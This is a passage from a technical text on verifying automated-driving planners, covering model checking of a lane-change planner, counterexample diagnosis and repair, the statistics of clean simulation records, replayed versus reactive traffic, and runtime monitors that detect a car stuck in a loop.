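A counterexample can also come from a mistake in the formal model. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), a language model writes the formal model from a description in ordinary English, for example of a car's doors, key and engine. The language model may leave out a precondition for an action such as driving off. The model checker's violation traces then serve as feedback for correcting the formal model.

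### The Bosch and Cariad study

König and colleagues applied model checking, replay and diagnosis to a planner that Bosch and Cariad were still developing. The part they checked decides whether to move to a faster lane and has more than 1,000 lines of C++. Developers changed the code too often to rewrite a model by hand each time, so the group built a tool that translates the code into the input language of the model checker nuXmv. Comments in the code match the planner's variables to those of the traffic model. Developers have to update these comments only when the planner starts using new data.

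The traffic model has three straight lanes in one direction and moves in steps of one second. At each step, every other car chooses an acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s² and may start a lane change or abandon one halfway. The main restriction is that the automated car must always be able to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s².

The planner receives data on the nearest car ahead and behind in its own lane and in each neighbouring lane. The group checked whether the automated car can ever overlap a car in front of it. nuXmv found two ways this can happen, and both involve a car missing from the planner's data.

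In one counterexample, the car directly ahead starts to leave the lane while a car further ahead brakes hard. The planner still follows the departing car, which is speeding up, so the automated car accelerates too and hits the braking car. Tracking two or three cars ahead would not solve the problem in general, because a longer row of cars could move aside and reveal a stationary one. König and colleagues conclude that the following distance must allow for the worst case.

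The automated car decides to move into the middle lane, which appears free, and signals for two steps before it moves. Meanwhile, another car moves into the middle lane from the far side. The planner does not account for that car because it was two lanes away, and the cars collide.

The group replayed both traces in a simulator running the full driving software, and the collisions occurred there too. They think ordinary testing would also have found these faults, but with considerably more effort.

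The industrial planner's code is confidential, so they published a substitute of about 100 lines with the same two faults. After they repaired the substitute, nuXmv proved that it never causes such a collision in the traffic model. They report no such proof for the industrial planner.

The table gives average times for the runs that finished on the industrial planner, with and without a limit on the number of steps.

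| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute or less | about 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 5 | about 5 minutes or less | – |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

The 5.7 days come from a single run. The group expected all the timed runs to end in a counterexample, so this figure is not the time for a completed proof. Other unbounded runs with three or four cars ran for days or weeks until somebody stopped them. The developers would accept about two minutes for a check on each code change, four hours for a nightly check and five days or more for a check before a release. Bounded search with up to four other cars fits within the two minutes. Adding more than two other cars never revealed a new kind of fault.

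König and colleagues report that small changes to the code or the traffic model can double or triple the running time, and that nobody can tell how long a run still has to go. nuXmv also keeps returning essentially the same counterexample until developers fix the fault. The group got two different counterexamples from the same version only by forbidding the automated car to change lanes in one of the searches. They consider the method infeasible for most neural-network planners at present.

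They also point out that no simplified traffic model can be right about both proofs and violations. They chose to risk reporting too many violations because replay can expose a false alarm, but there is no comparable check for a proof. How far their model actually errs in that direction is still an open question.

The property checked was a safety property, but progress also matters for one of the suggested repairs, a more flexible way to cancel a lane change. Other cars in the model can start and abandon lane changes any number of times. A planner that cancels its own lane change each time might therefore signal and cancel forever, and a collision check would not reveal that loop.

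### From the failure back to the decision

A trace is easier to diagnose if it contains nothing irrelevant. The engineer can remove a car or a step and check whether the violation remains. The collision with the braking car, for example, needs only two other cars.

The path leading into a lasso's cycle may also be unnecessary. Suppose the search returns W0, W1, N1, P, D, W1, N0, W1. The car passes one van and gets stuck behind the next. Since W1 is a permitted starting state, we can drop everything before its second occurrence and keep W1, N0, W1. We can't replace the cycle with endless waiting in W0, because that would not contain a gap.

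The faulty decision often comes before the visible failure. In the first Bosch and Cariad trace, the wrong decision comes at step six and the crash at step seven. In the second, the crash comes at step six, but König and colleagues place the wrong decision at step two, when the planner chooses to change lanes. One could also blame the planner for not cancelling the lane change later. These two diagnoses lead to different repairs. The planner could take account of cars further to the side before it decides, or it could keep checking afterwards.

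In a lasso there is no last chance to avoid the failure, because the same choices repeat. We therefore look for a decision that would break the cycle if the planner made it differently. In the cycle W1, N0, the car decides to nose out and then to withdraw. If it did not nose out, it would just wait in W, so the decision to change is the withdrawal.

### Later industrial work

In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) checked C++ code for cruise control and lane keeping. They first computed a set of states in which some control can always keep the car safe, assuming the road and the car ahead stay within stated limits. A model checker for C then searched this set for a state from which the controller would take the car out of the set in one step. A counterexample is therefore one state and one step, and the checker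 does not have to follow long runs.

Of seven controllers, only the two that optimise over several future steps passed, after 6.1 and 7.8 minutes. The other five failed after 2.5 to 21.4 minutes. The faulty cruise controllers all braked too little when the car ahead was already too close and braked. Changing a single constant from 2 to 4 made one steering controller pass. The computed sets are slightly smaller than the largest possible ones, so leaving a set is not always dangerous.

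Nenchev and colleagues suggest turning the counterexamples into automated tests and running the checks whenever the code changes. They too checked only safety. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of Apollo's planner to find possible transitions between driving situations, but used them to generate tests rather than proofs. The tests reached about 84% of the planner's functions and 63% of its decisions. Klauck's Bosch presentation comes closer to progress, but its requirements are for an indoor cleaning robot rather than a car in traffic. The robot must dock within five seconds once it is near its dock, and it must clean enough of the floor.

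### Retraining on counterexamples

If the planner is a neural network, repair usually means more training, because there is no faulty line of code to change. When Mandal and colleagues retrained their docking controller and its certificate, they included states near each counterexample because a network might otherwise correct its output only at the counterexample itself. They also reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to a fiftieth of its original value.

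The counterexamples here are violations of the certificate's conditions, not failed dockings. The certificate may be wrong even if the controller is sound, so it makes sense to retrain both.

*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, combines retraining with splitting merged states. It divides positions and speeds into boxes and gives the network the box instead of the exact state. The network then chooses one action for the whole box, which makes it possible to build a finite model and check it for liveness as well as safety. If a check fails, the program splits the boxes where the property fails and retrains the network.

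Splitting a box makes the model more precise, as in Clarke and colleagues' method, and also lets the controller act differently in each part. But retraining can change the action in every other box, so the program has to check all the properties again after each round. Jin and colleagues' method needs exact equations of motion. They tested it on six standard control problems, such as driving a car up a hill, none of which involved other traffic.

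### Repairing the car behind the van

The diagnosis of the lasso W1, N0 suggests a repair that changes only the row for N0. When the gap closes, the car holds its place in N instead of withdrawing to W.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| W0 | W0, W1 |
| W1 | N0, N1 |
| N0 | N0, N1 |
| N1 | P |
| P | D |
| D | W0, W1 |

Once we delete D, the only cycles left are the self-loops on W0 and N0. Neither contains a gap, so G F g → G F D now holds. The car needs one gap to nose out and another, at any later time, to pass.

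The old lasso becomes a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that the fault has not returned. The test should store the starting state and the traffic, but not the car's own moves, because a repaired planner moves differently. With a gap at every other step, the repaired car goes through W, N, N, P and D, so it passes the van after four steps. The test needs a deadline so that it ends, and four steps is enough here.

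A planner that passes this test still needs a new search. Suppose a developer had kept the withdrawal and made the car wait one extra step before nosing out. With a gap at every other step, the car would nose out just as the next gap opened, and the planner would pass the old test. With a gap at every third step, the car would nose out one step too early, withdraw, and be back in W when the gap came, so the planner would have a new lasso, three steps long.

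### When progress and safety conflict

Holding the car in N creates a safety problem, because it may stand partly in the oncoming lane for any length of time. Suppose a safety rule requires the car to leave N at the next step if there is no gap:

G ((N ∧ ¬g) → X ¬N).

The original planner obeys this rule, since N0 always leads to W. The repaired planner breaks it with the trace W1, N0, N0.

Two requirements may be compatible even if a planner meets only one of them. In Mandal and colleagues' simulations, a controller with two layers of four neurons always kept to the speed limit but docked in only 10% of runs. One with two layers of eight always docked but kept to the limit in only 11%. A controller with two layers of 64 did both in every run.

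A better planner cannot solve the problem with the van. Assume that the car obeys the safety rule and can start to pass only from N and only when there is a gap. Suppose there is a gap exactly when the car is not in N. Each time the car noses out, it finds no gap and has to go back under the safety rule. Gaps keep recurring because the car cannot stay in N, so G F g holds, but the car never passes. The same construction works for any fixed rule for when to nose out, even one that uses memory, because the resulting traffic is one of the sequences that G F g allows.

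The engineers therefore have to change a requirement or an assumption. They can keep the safety rule and assume that gaps of two steps recur, so the original planner already makes progress. On a street with only shorter gaps, a car using that planner may wait forever unless it can take another route or call for help. The engineers can instead keep the weaker assumption and let the car stand in N, which may be acceptable if oncoming cars have room to get by.

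If the oncoming cars do not have room to pass, the repaired planner can make its own assumption false. They stop in front of the car, no gap ever appears, and G F g fails. The formula G F g → G F D is then true although nobody is moving. In the model, g is free, so the car's position has no effect on the oncoming traffic. To find this deadlock, the traffic model has to include drivers who stop for a car in N, and the engineers have to check whether gaps still recur.

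## What a clean simulation record shows

Suppose a developer runs the original planner for the parked-van scenario in a million simulated rides, and the car passes the van every time. The search of the model has already shown that this planner can get stuck moving between W1 and N0 forever. The clean record is consistent with that result for five reasons.

- Every simulated run ends, so no run can contain an endless loop.
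- The runs are a sample, and a sample can miss a rare failure.
- Traffic in the simulator may behave differently from traffic on the road.
- Developers change the software after the test.
- The simulator may log a loop as a time-out, and an analyst may then discard the run.

Good records have hidden such faults before, both in Alice's simulations and in the training results of the Turtlebot policies.

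### Runs with a time limit

Because every run ends, a simulation can only count missed deadlines, such as "no pass within 100 steps". A car that is in a loop from the start misses every deadline, so a low rate of missed deadlines means that such loops are also rare, though loops that begin later may not be.

For example, the programming error that strands the car after the fiftieth van cannot take effect in the first 200 steps. A million runs of 100 steps can therefore all be clean even though every car with this software gets stuck on a long enough street.

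### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a run misses its deadline, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and we can look for the value of p at which its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

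p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent runs contain no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true probability were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. It is not the probability that the planner's failure rate is below 3/n.

A million clean rides are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in a million. For a service that gives 500,000 rides a week, that is 1.5 stuck cars a week. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record can't show that. To bring the upper bound down to one stuck car a year, the developer would need about 78 million clean rides.

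The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the million rides come from 1,000 recorded street scenes, each run 1,000 times with small variations. If the result depends almost entirely on the scene, the developer has effectively run 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives reliability claims for tests that may be related in this way. In its driving example, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

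Discarding time-outs can distort the upper bound even more. Suppose 200 of the million runs reach the time limit, and the analyst drops them as simulator faults. The remaining record is clean, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in a million. If all 200 were loops, the bound should be about 225 in a million, which is 75 times higher.

It is hard to say how many of the 200 belong in the count. As in Goyal and colleagues' CARLA tests, some may come from needless braking and others from a blocked road, and a log that records only "time-out" doesn't show which caused each one.

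In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a similar gap in the data. Their example is a monitor that either allows the planner's next move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, claims based on it can be dangerously optimistic, even when the analyst tries to use the data cautiously.

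A safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. To label the intervention correctly, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, to find out whether a car waited needlessly behind a van, an engineer has to rerun the scene with the car pulling out, and the answer depends on how the simulated drivers respond.

### The same argument in miles

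The best-known argument against relying on test driving uses the same arithmetic. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

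That distance only gives an upper bound on the fatality rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 fatalities had occurred. At human drivers' fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars.

Waymo's fleet has now reached the smaller of these distances. Waymo reports that it drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it had earlier reported driving more than four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would have covered the remaining 3.7 million miles in less than a week.

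Waymo's mileage does not show that its fatality rate is below the 2013 average. The 275 million miles needed to show this must be free of fatalities, and Waymo reports deaths only in a category combined with serious injuries. One fatality would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Waymo writes that its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison of fatalities. It also advises against using a national average, because crash rates vary widely from place to place.

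Measuring more common failures takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock note that a few million miles could be enough for crashes or injuries. Getting stuck is probably also easier to measure than death. An operator who accepts one stuck ride in 10,000 needs only 30,000 rides without getting stuck to demonstrate that rate, provided that somebody has defined "stuck" and recorded it. Waymo's safety figures cover crashes, so they don't show how often its cars get stuck. Its cars can also request remote help from a person, so a ride can end on time even if the planner would not have completed it alone.

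### What prior evidence is worth

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the mileage. Developers usually have other evidence about a vehicle before it drives on public roads, and Bayesian methods combine that evidence with the driving record.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the fatality rate is at most ε", where ε is a hundredth of the human rate p. The statement doesn't specify how the probability is spread below and above ε, so the paper uses the distribution that gives the least confidence in the final claim. It calls this conservative Bayesian inference.

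For a record without fatalities, the calculation is short. In the worst case, the vehicle either has rate ε, with probability θ, or a rate just above p, with probability 1 − θ. Each mile without a fatality is slightly more likely at the lower rate. After n such miles, the odds in favour of the lower rate are about

θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)n).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With strong prior evidence (θ = 0.9), the odds start at 9 to 1, so the driving record has to multiply them by only 19/9. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With weak prior evidence (θ = 0.1), the odds start at 1 to 9 and the record has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

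The same formula applies to stuck cars. Suppose the developer wants to show that a car gets stuck in at most 3 of every million rides, and is already 90% confident that the true rate is at most a hundredth of that. About 250,000 clean rides are then enough, instead of the million needed without that prior confidence.

The prior confidence needs its own justification. A proof of G F (g ∧ X g) → G F D could provide some of it, because the remaining doubts would be whether the code matches the model and whether real streets keep providing two-step gaps. A clean record from the same simulator can't, because that would count the same evidence twice. The prior also limits what the developer can conclude. In Zhao and colleagues' method, no amount of clean driving supports a claim that the rate is below ε, because the prior gives no reason to believe the rate is that low.

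In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing-list discussion, Strigini (2025) defends Kalra and Paddock against the criticism that their assumptions are too simple. He agrees that it is normally unrealistic to assume that the vehicle and its driving conditions stay constant. But he argues that the calculation shows what the mileage could prove under the best possible conditions, and that some developers still claim more. He also thinks it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence developers already had, although strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

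### When the software or the streets change

A clean record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Roohi and colleagues repeat a calculation by the designers of RSS, who wanted to demonstrate a rate of one fatality per billion hours. Demonstrating it takes a billion hours of data, or 1,000 people driving day and night for 114 years. Any update to the system, however small, requires collecting all the data again.

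Operators combine data from different software versions. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few miles for a reliable comparison. Waymo says it assesses each new release separately before deployment. The combined record fairly summarizes the service so far, but it does not establish the current planner's failure rate.

The streets also change. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep encountering unexpected situations as the service expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

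Repeating every test may be unnecessary if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle tested in winter and then in summer. They want to show that it fails in at most one of 1,000 summer scenarios. Their assessor is 80% confident beforehand that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

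With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter data, confidence in the summer claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 additional summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

A very long clean record can even count against the claim. Zhao and colleagues considered a vehicle that moves from one city to another, and assumed 80% prior confidence that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. Clean miles in the first city initially reduced the number needed in the second, but beyond a certain point they increased it. This happens because the worst-case prior includes a small chance that the vehicle is almost perfect in the first city and just misses the required rate in the second, and every clean mile in the first city makes that explanation more plausible.

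The same method applies to a new software version if the assessor has good reason to think it is no worse than the old one. For a neural-network planner, that reason may be weak, because longer training sometimes introduced loops into the Turtlebot policies.

### The parked van with random gaps

Suppose that in a simulation of the parked van, the oncoming lane has a gap at each step with probability 1/2, independently of the other steps. The car starts in W. It needs one gap to nose out and another at the next step to begin the pass. After n steps, it is still behind the van exactly when no two consecutive steps had gaps.

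Let aₙ be the number of such sequences. If a sequence ends without a gap, the first n − 1 tosses can be any allowed sequence. If it ends with a gap, the toss before that must be a "no gap", and the first n − 2 tosses can be any allowed sequence. So

aₙ = aₙ₋₁ + aₙ₋₂,

with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. These are Fibonacci numbers, the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ... in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If F(k) is the k-th of them, aₙ is F(n + 2). All 2ⁿ sequences are equally likely, so the chance that the car has not begun to pass after n steps is F(n + 2)/2ⁿ.

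| Steps | Chance that the car has not begun to pass | Expected number in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 140,625 |
| 20 | 1.7% | 16,891 |
| 50 | 3 in 100,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 7 in 10 billion | 0.0007 |

With a limit of 100 steps, the chance that a million runs include even one failure is only about one in 1,400, so the developer will almost certainly get a clean record. With a limit of 20 steps, the same planner in the same traffic would fail almost 17,000 times, and nearly all of those failures would be ordinary waits that soon end.

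If drivers who react to the automated car replace the coin, the car never passes the van. When the car noses out, the next oncoming driver stops just short of it, so the planner counts the lane as occupied and pulls the car back. The driver then goes past the van, leaving a gap behind, and the car noses out again in front of the next driver. There is a gap whenever the car is in W, but never when it is in N. This loop between W1 and N0 occurs in every run.

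In both simulators, the lane is clear half the time, so a developer who measured how often a real street has a gap and matched the simulator to that figure could not tell which simulator was right. The developer would need to know whether gaps on the real street close because the car edges out.

The loop can persist even if some drivers behave differently. Suppose one driver in ten leaves enough room for the car to pass, and the others stop as before. The car then makes 50 attempts in 100 steps, and the chance that they all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is about seven million times the chance with coin tosses.

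### Replayed and reactive traffic

Many simulators take their traffic from recordings of real streets. The planner being tested drives the automated car, and all the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The traffic is realistic as long as the automated car does what the car that made the recording did. If it does something else, the other vehicles don't react.

A replay cannot show the loop that occurs with reacting drivers, because the recording fixes every value of g before the run starts and nosing out never makes a driver stop. The planner passes the van as soon as the recording contains two successive gaps. If there is no such pair, the car waits, but only until the recording ends.

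Replay also produces failures that would not happen on the road. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned planners in a simulator built from real driving logs, running 656 episodes with replayed traffic and then repeating them with traffic that reacts. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of those 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed vehicle drove into the planner's car, which had left its recorded path. Such episodes are of little use for testing progress, because the crash ends them before it is clear whether the car would have arrived.

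The planner's at-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139. According to the paper's abstract, this means that replay under-counts them, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The reactive vehicles in this simulator follow their recorded path and speed until something blocks them, then brake, and afterwards return to their recorded timetable. An oncoming car following that rule could stop when the automated car noses out and continue when it withdraws, and this behaviour traps our planner. Li and colleagues did not test whether real drivers behave this way. Their results also depended heavily on the traffic model. When they replaced it with a few vehicles that followed a simple car-following formula, about half the episodes switched from collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with only 5 to 6% when they repeated episodes without any change.

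*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests the traffic models themselves. In its 2,636 scenarios, the automated car departs from its recorded behaviour, for instance by turning a different way or slowing down. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, at least one collided with the car in 83% of the scenarios. The benchmark includes only scenarios in which the other drivers would need to respond, so 83% is not the failure rate of replay in general.

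Zhang and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that score a traffic model by how closely it matches recorded driving. In such benchmarks, the model often controls the automated car as well as the others, and can coordinate them. When one model plans both cars' movements together in the parked-van example, the cars don't need to hesitate in front of each other. Zhang and colleagues instead feed in the automated car's path separately.

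Each scenario lasts only eight seconds after the starting moment. The first version of our planner checked the road every six seconds, so it would make at most two checks in that time. If both failed, we could not tell whether the planner was stuck in a loop or just waiting as it normally would.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a driving model with reactive traffic but deliberately tests it with replayed traffic. With reactive traffic, a poor result might come from the model controlling the other vehicles, whereas replayed traffic is the same for every model tested. Replay is therefore a reasonable way to compare two models on short stretches of road, but it is unsuitable for finding out whether a planner and other drivers can block each other.

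Benchmark designers are moving towards learned traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based vehicles in nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, with vehicles controlled by a model trained on driving data. Such a model can reproduce the hesitant driver only if it has learned from its training data how people respond to a car that noses out and withdraws. Recordings of human drivers may contain few examples of this, because a person who has nosed out twice will often go ahead.

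### Searching for rare failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to use a simulator. With coin tosses, the developer would need about 1.4 billion runs on average to see one 100-step wait. Falsification, a directed search for a violating run, can find the loop almost immediately.

The search needs a score that rises as traffic gets closer to a violation. The number of gaps that open before the car passes, which is also what k-liveness counts, works better than the length of the wait, because a search that maximizes the wait keeps the lane full forever and breaks the assumption that gaps recur. To raise the gap count, the search has to keep opening gaps and close each one as the car starts to pull out. If it chooses g one step at a time, it finds the loop after two steps.

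Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues use, treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls disturbances in the simulated surroundings. The learner gets a reward when the planner fails and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, which steers it toward the most probable failures. Other methods train a model to drive the surrounding cars in ways that make the planner fail. Either approach could find drivers who stop when the car noses out, if the simulator lets drivers react to the car.

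These searches find failures but don't show how often they occur. Importance sampling can also estimate their frequency. For the parked van, we change the simulator so that the gap always closes when the car is in N, while the coin still decides when the car is in W. Now every run goes 100 steps without a pass. To correct for the change, we start each run's weight at 1 and halve it every time the car is in N, because the coin would have closed the gap only half the time. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a run in the original simulator goes 100 steps without a pass.

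Ten thousand such runs give the figure of 7 in 10 billion with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need about 200 billion runs for the same precision. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have already applied importance sampling to complete driving systems, and that such methods typically depend on fully specified prior beliefs, detailed data or a validated simulation model.

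The last condition matters most here. The estimate of 7 in 10 billion is correct for coin-toss traffic. But the altered simulator, in which the gap closes every time the car noses out, behaves like the street with the reacting drivers. The weights give those runs almost no influence on the estimate because such runs would be extremely rare if gaps were independent. On a street where drivers do stop, those runs are typical, so the weights are wrong.

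A statistical guarantee applies to the distribution the runs are drawn from. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure probability by weighting every scenario by how often it occurs in actual operation. A test suite of deliberately difficult scenarios weights them differently, so passing all of them doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary driving. Neither does a high coverage score, which measures how many kinds of situation the tests include.

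Finding more faults does not always make a planner much more reliable. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may help less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years. They conclude that neither difficult scenarios nor ordinary mileage is always the better test. Developers of scenario tests still lack an agreed rule for when to stop testing.

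### How far to trust the simulator

A simulator's images, like its traffic, can distort a planner's results. In Li and colleagues' tests, the planner VAD completed on average 42% of its route when the simulator cleaned up its artificial camera images, and 10% when it didn't. Someone who saw only the 10% figure might have blamed the planner for failing to make progress. *RECAST* (2026) similarly reports that the same planner got different results when only the method of drawing another vehicle changed.

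Li and colleagues mark the steps at which the images are good enough for the planner's own object detection. The car must be within two metres sideways of the recorded path for VAD, or three for another planner, UniAD, and its heading must be within 10 degrees of the recorded one. Across all episodes, 78% of steps met these conditions, but only 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened at such steps.

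Passing a parked van means moving sideways about three metres, roughly the width of a lane. If the recording car stayed behind the van, passing it would take the automated car to the edge of the trusted range or beyond. This kind of simulation is therefore better at showing that the car waits than at showing what happens when it passes.

Learned world models may ease this restriction, because they generate the whole scene, including camera and laser data, instead of rebuilding a particular recording. Waymo (2026) introduced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Its engineers can change the car's actions to test, for instance, whether it could safely have driven on instead of yielding, and so whether a wait was needless. They can also add other road users and change their behaviour.

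Waymo says some scenes, such as negotiating passage in a narrow lane, need longer simulations. These require more computation, and image quality is harder to maintain. A more efficient version of the model can run longer scenes. Waymo's announcement describes the results as highly realistic but gives no measured comparison between simulated and real drivers.

Comparing simulations with track tests matters because a simulator can underestimate danger. In track tests of Baidu's Apollo software, the car came much closer to a pedestrian than the simulator had predicted. Zhao and colleagues say there is still no rigorous way to translate a simulator's accuracy into a level of risk on the road.

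Several standards apply to this evidence. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a faulty component. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to artificial intelligence, and UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence for a safety claim. ISO 21448 is the closest fit for a planner that loops when nothing is broken. But these standards address risk, so a car that waits forever in a harmless place may satisfy them.

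The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems and the EU's 2022 type-approval regulation both allow manufacturers to use simulation as evidence. But manufacturers have to show that their simulation tools are credible, which includes comparing simulation results with physical tests.

In the parked van example, whether the simulator passes depends on which statistic is compared. The coin-toss simulator would pass a check on how often the lane is clear but fail one on how often a gap closes just after a car edges out. The second check requires data from real drivers facing a car that behaves like this one.

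## Detecting loops in vehicles on the road

Even after a proof and a long clean simulation record, a car may meet drivers that neither the model nor the simulator included. Operators therefore also need to detect loops while their cars are driving. They can do this with a monitor, a program that checks a run as it happens and raises an alarm when something is wrong. Unlike a model checker, which can examine every run of a model, a monitor can check only the part of a single run that has already happened.

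### What a monitor can report

A monitor can report a violation of "the car never hits anything" as soon as the car hits something. It can't report a violation of G F D, the requirement that the car keep passing vans, because a car that has spent an hour behind one van may still pass it in the next minute and keep passing vans forever. It can't confirm that G F D holds either, because a car that has passed a thousand vans may get stuck behind the next one.

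Computer scientists call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still allow a final verdict. The verdict is "violated" once no further events could satisfy the property, and "satisfied" once no further events could violate it.

| Requirement | Can the monitor report a violation? | Can it report success? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬collision | Yes, at the impact | No | Yes |
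| F D | No | Yes, at the first D | Yes |
| G F≤k D | Yes, after k + 1 steps without D | No | Yes |
| G F D | No | No | No |

The liveness property F D ("eventually D") is monitorable only because a monitor can detect when D occurs. No monitor can detect a violation of a liveness property from the record alone. Assuming that gaps recur doesn't help, because the monitor can't confirm that assumption either.

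The repeated-state argument could prove that a car is stuck in a loop, but it needs the complete state, which a monitor on a real road doesn't have. In practice, a loop alarm therefore means that the car either has missed a deadline or is probably stuck.

### Time limits, repeated places and remaining distance

The simplest substitute for G F D is a timer that restarts at every progress event and raises an alarm when it runs out. It catches any loop that contains no such event, whatever the cause, but only after the full time limit. A poorly chosen event can let a loop go undetected. For example, if the timer restarts every 100 metres driven, a car circling a large car park can keep restarting it and never trigger the alarm.

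A repeated-state detector can be faster, and it doesn't have to store the whole drive. It can keep one saved state, compare each new state with it, and replace the saved one after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps. Once the saved state is on the loop and the next replacement is at least one lap away, the detector must find a match. For the van's loop between W1 and N0, that happens at step four.

Exact states rarely recur on a road, so a practical detector would compare coarser features, such as the stretch of road, the direction of travel and the destination. If a lap of a car park takes 50 seconds and the alarm goes off when the car enters the same stretch for the third time, the alarm comes 100 seconds after the first entry. This rule would also flag a car that circles the block twice, though it may have good reason to, such as looking for somewhere to pick up a passenger. The detector also needs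 a timer to catch a stationary car, which never re-enters a stretch.

The monitor can count the car's failed attempts to pass the parked van. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024. If nine in ten drivers stop when the car noses out, and each stop leads to a failed attempt, the chance is about 35%. Ten straight failures are about 350 times more likely in the second case, so they are strong evidence of a loop, but not proof.

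Another monitor is based on a ranking function. It stores the shortest remaining distance to the destination so far and raises an alarm if the car doesn't reduce it by at least 50 metres within five minutes. A car that shuttles back and forth doesn't reduce this minimum, and the 50-metre requirement means that ever smaller gains can't keep preventing the alarm. A five-kilometre trip allows at most 100 such reductions, so it can last at most 500 minutes without an alarm. This limit is very loose, but the timer that restarts every 100 metres doesn't limit the trip's duration.

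Detours cause false alarms. If a closed road adds two kilometres to the route, a car averaging 20 km/h needs more than six minutes to beat its old record. The monitor could start a new record for each new route, but then a planner that kept switching between two routes would never trigger it. Allowing only a few new records per trip avoids this.

### Choosing a limit for red lights

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 stops at traffic lights a day. One ordinary wait in 100 lasts longer than two minutes, and each further minute cuts that share by a factor of ten. Another ten cars a day get stuck. Staff spend two minutes on each false alarm, and the operator considers a minute of a stuck car in the road as bad as five minutes of staff time.

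| Time limit | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Total delay before the ten real alarms | Daily cost in staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,000 | 1% | 20 minutes | 2,100 |
| 3 minutes | 100 | 9% | 30 minutes | 350 |
| 4 minutes | 10 | 50% | 40 minutes | 220 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 91% | 50 minutes | 252 |

A four-minute limit is the cheapest of these. With a two-minute limit, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, and staff might start to ignore them. The best limit also depends on how common long waits are on the streets. If roadworks made them ten times as common, the best limit would rise to five minutes.

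The monitor could instead count green lights, and raise an alarm when the car has been first in line for two greens without moving. A long red light would then cause no false alarm. But this method fails if the car misreads the light or a power cut turns it off, so the monitor would also need a longer time limit, perhaps ten minutes, as a backup.

### Getting out of a loop

If the monitor responds to an alarm only by triggering a replan, a deterministic planner with the same input will return the same plan, so the input has to change. For example, the software could mark the blocked street as closed for five minutes.

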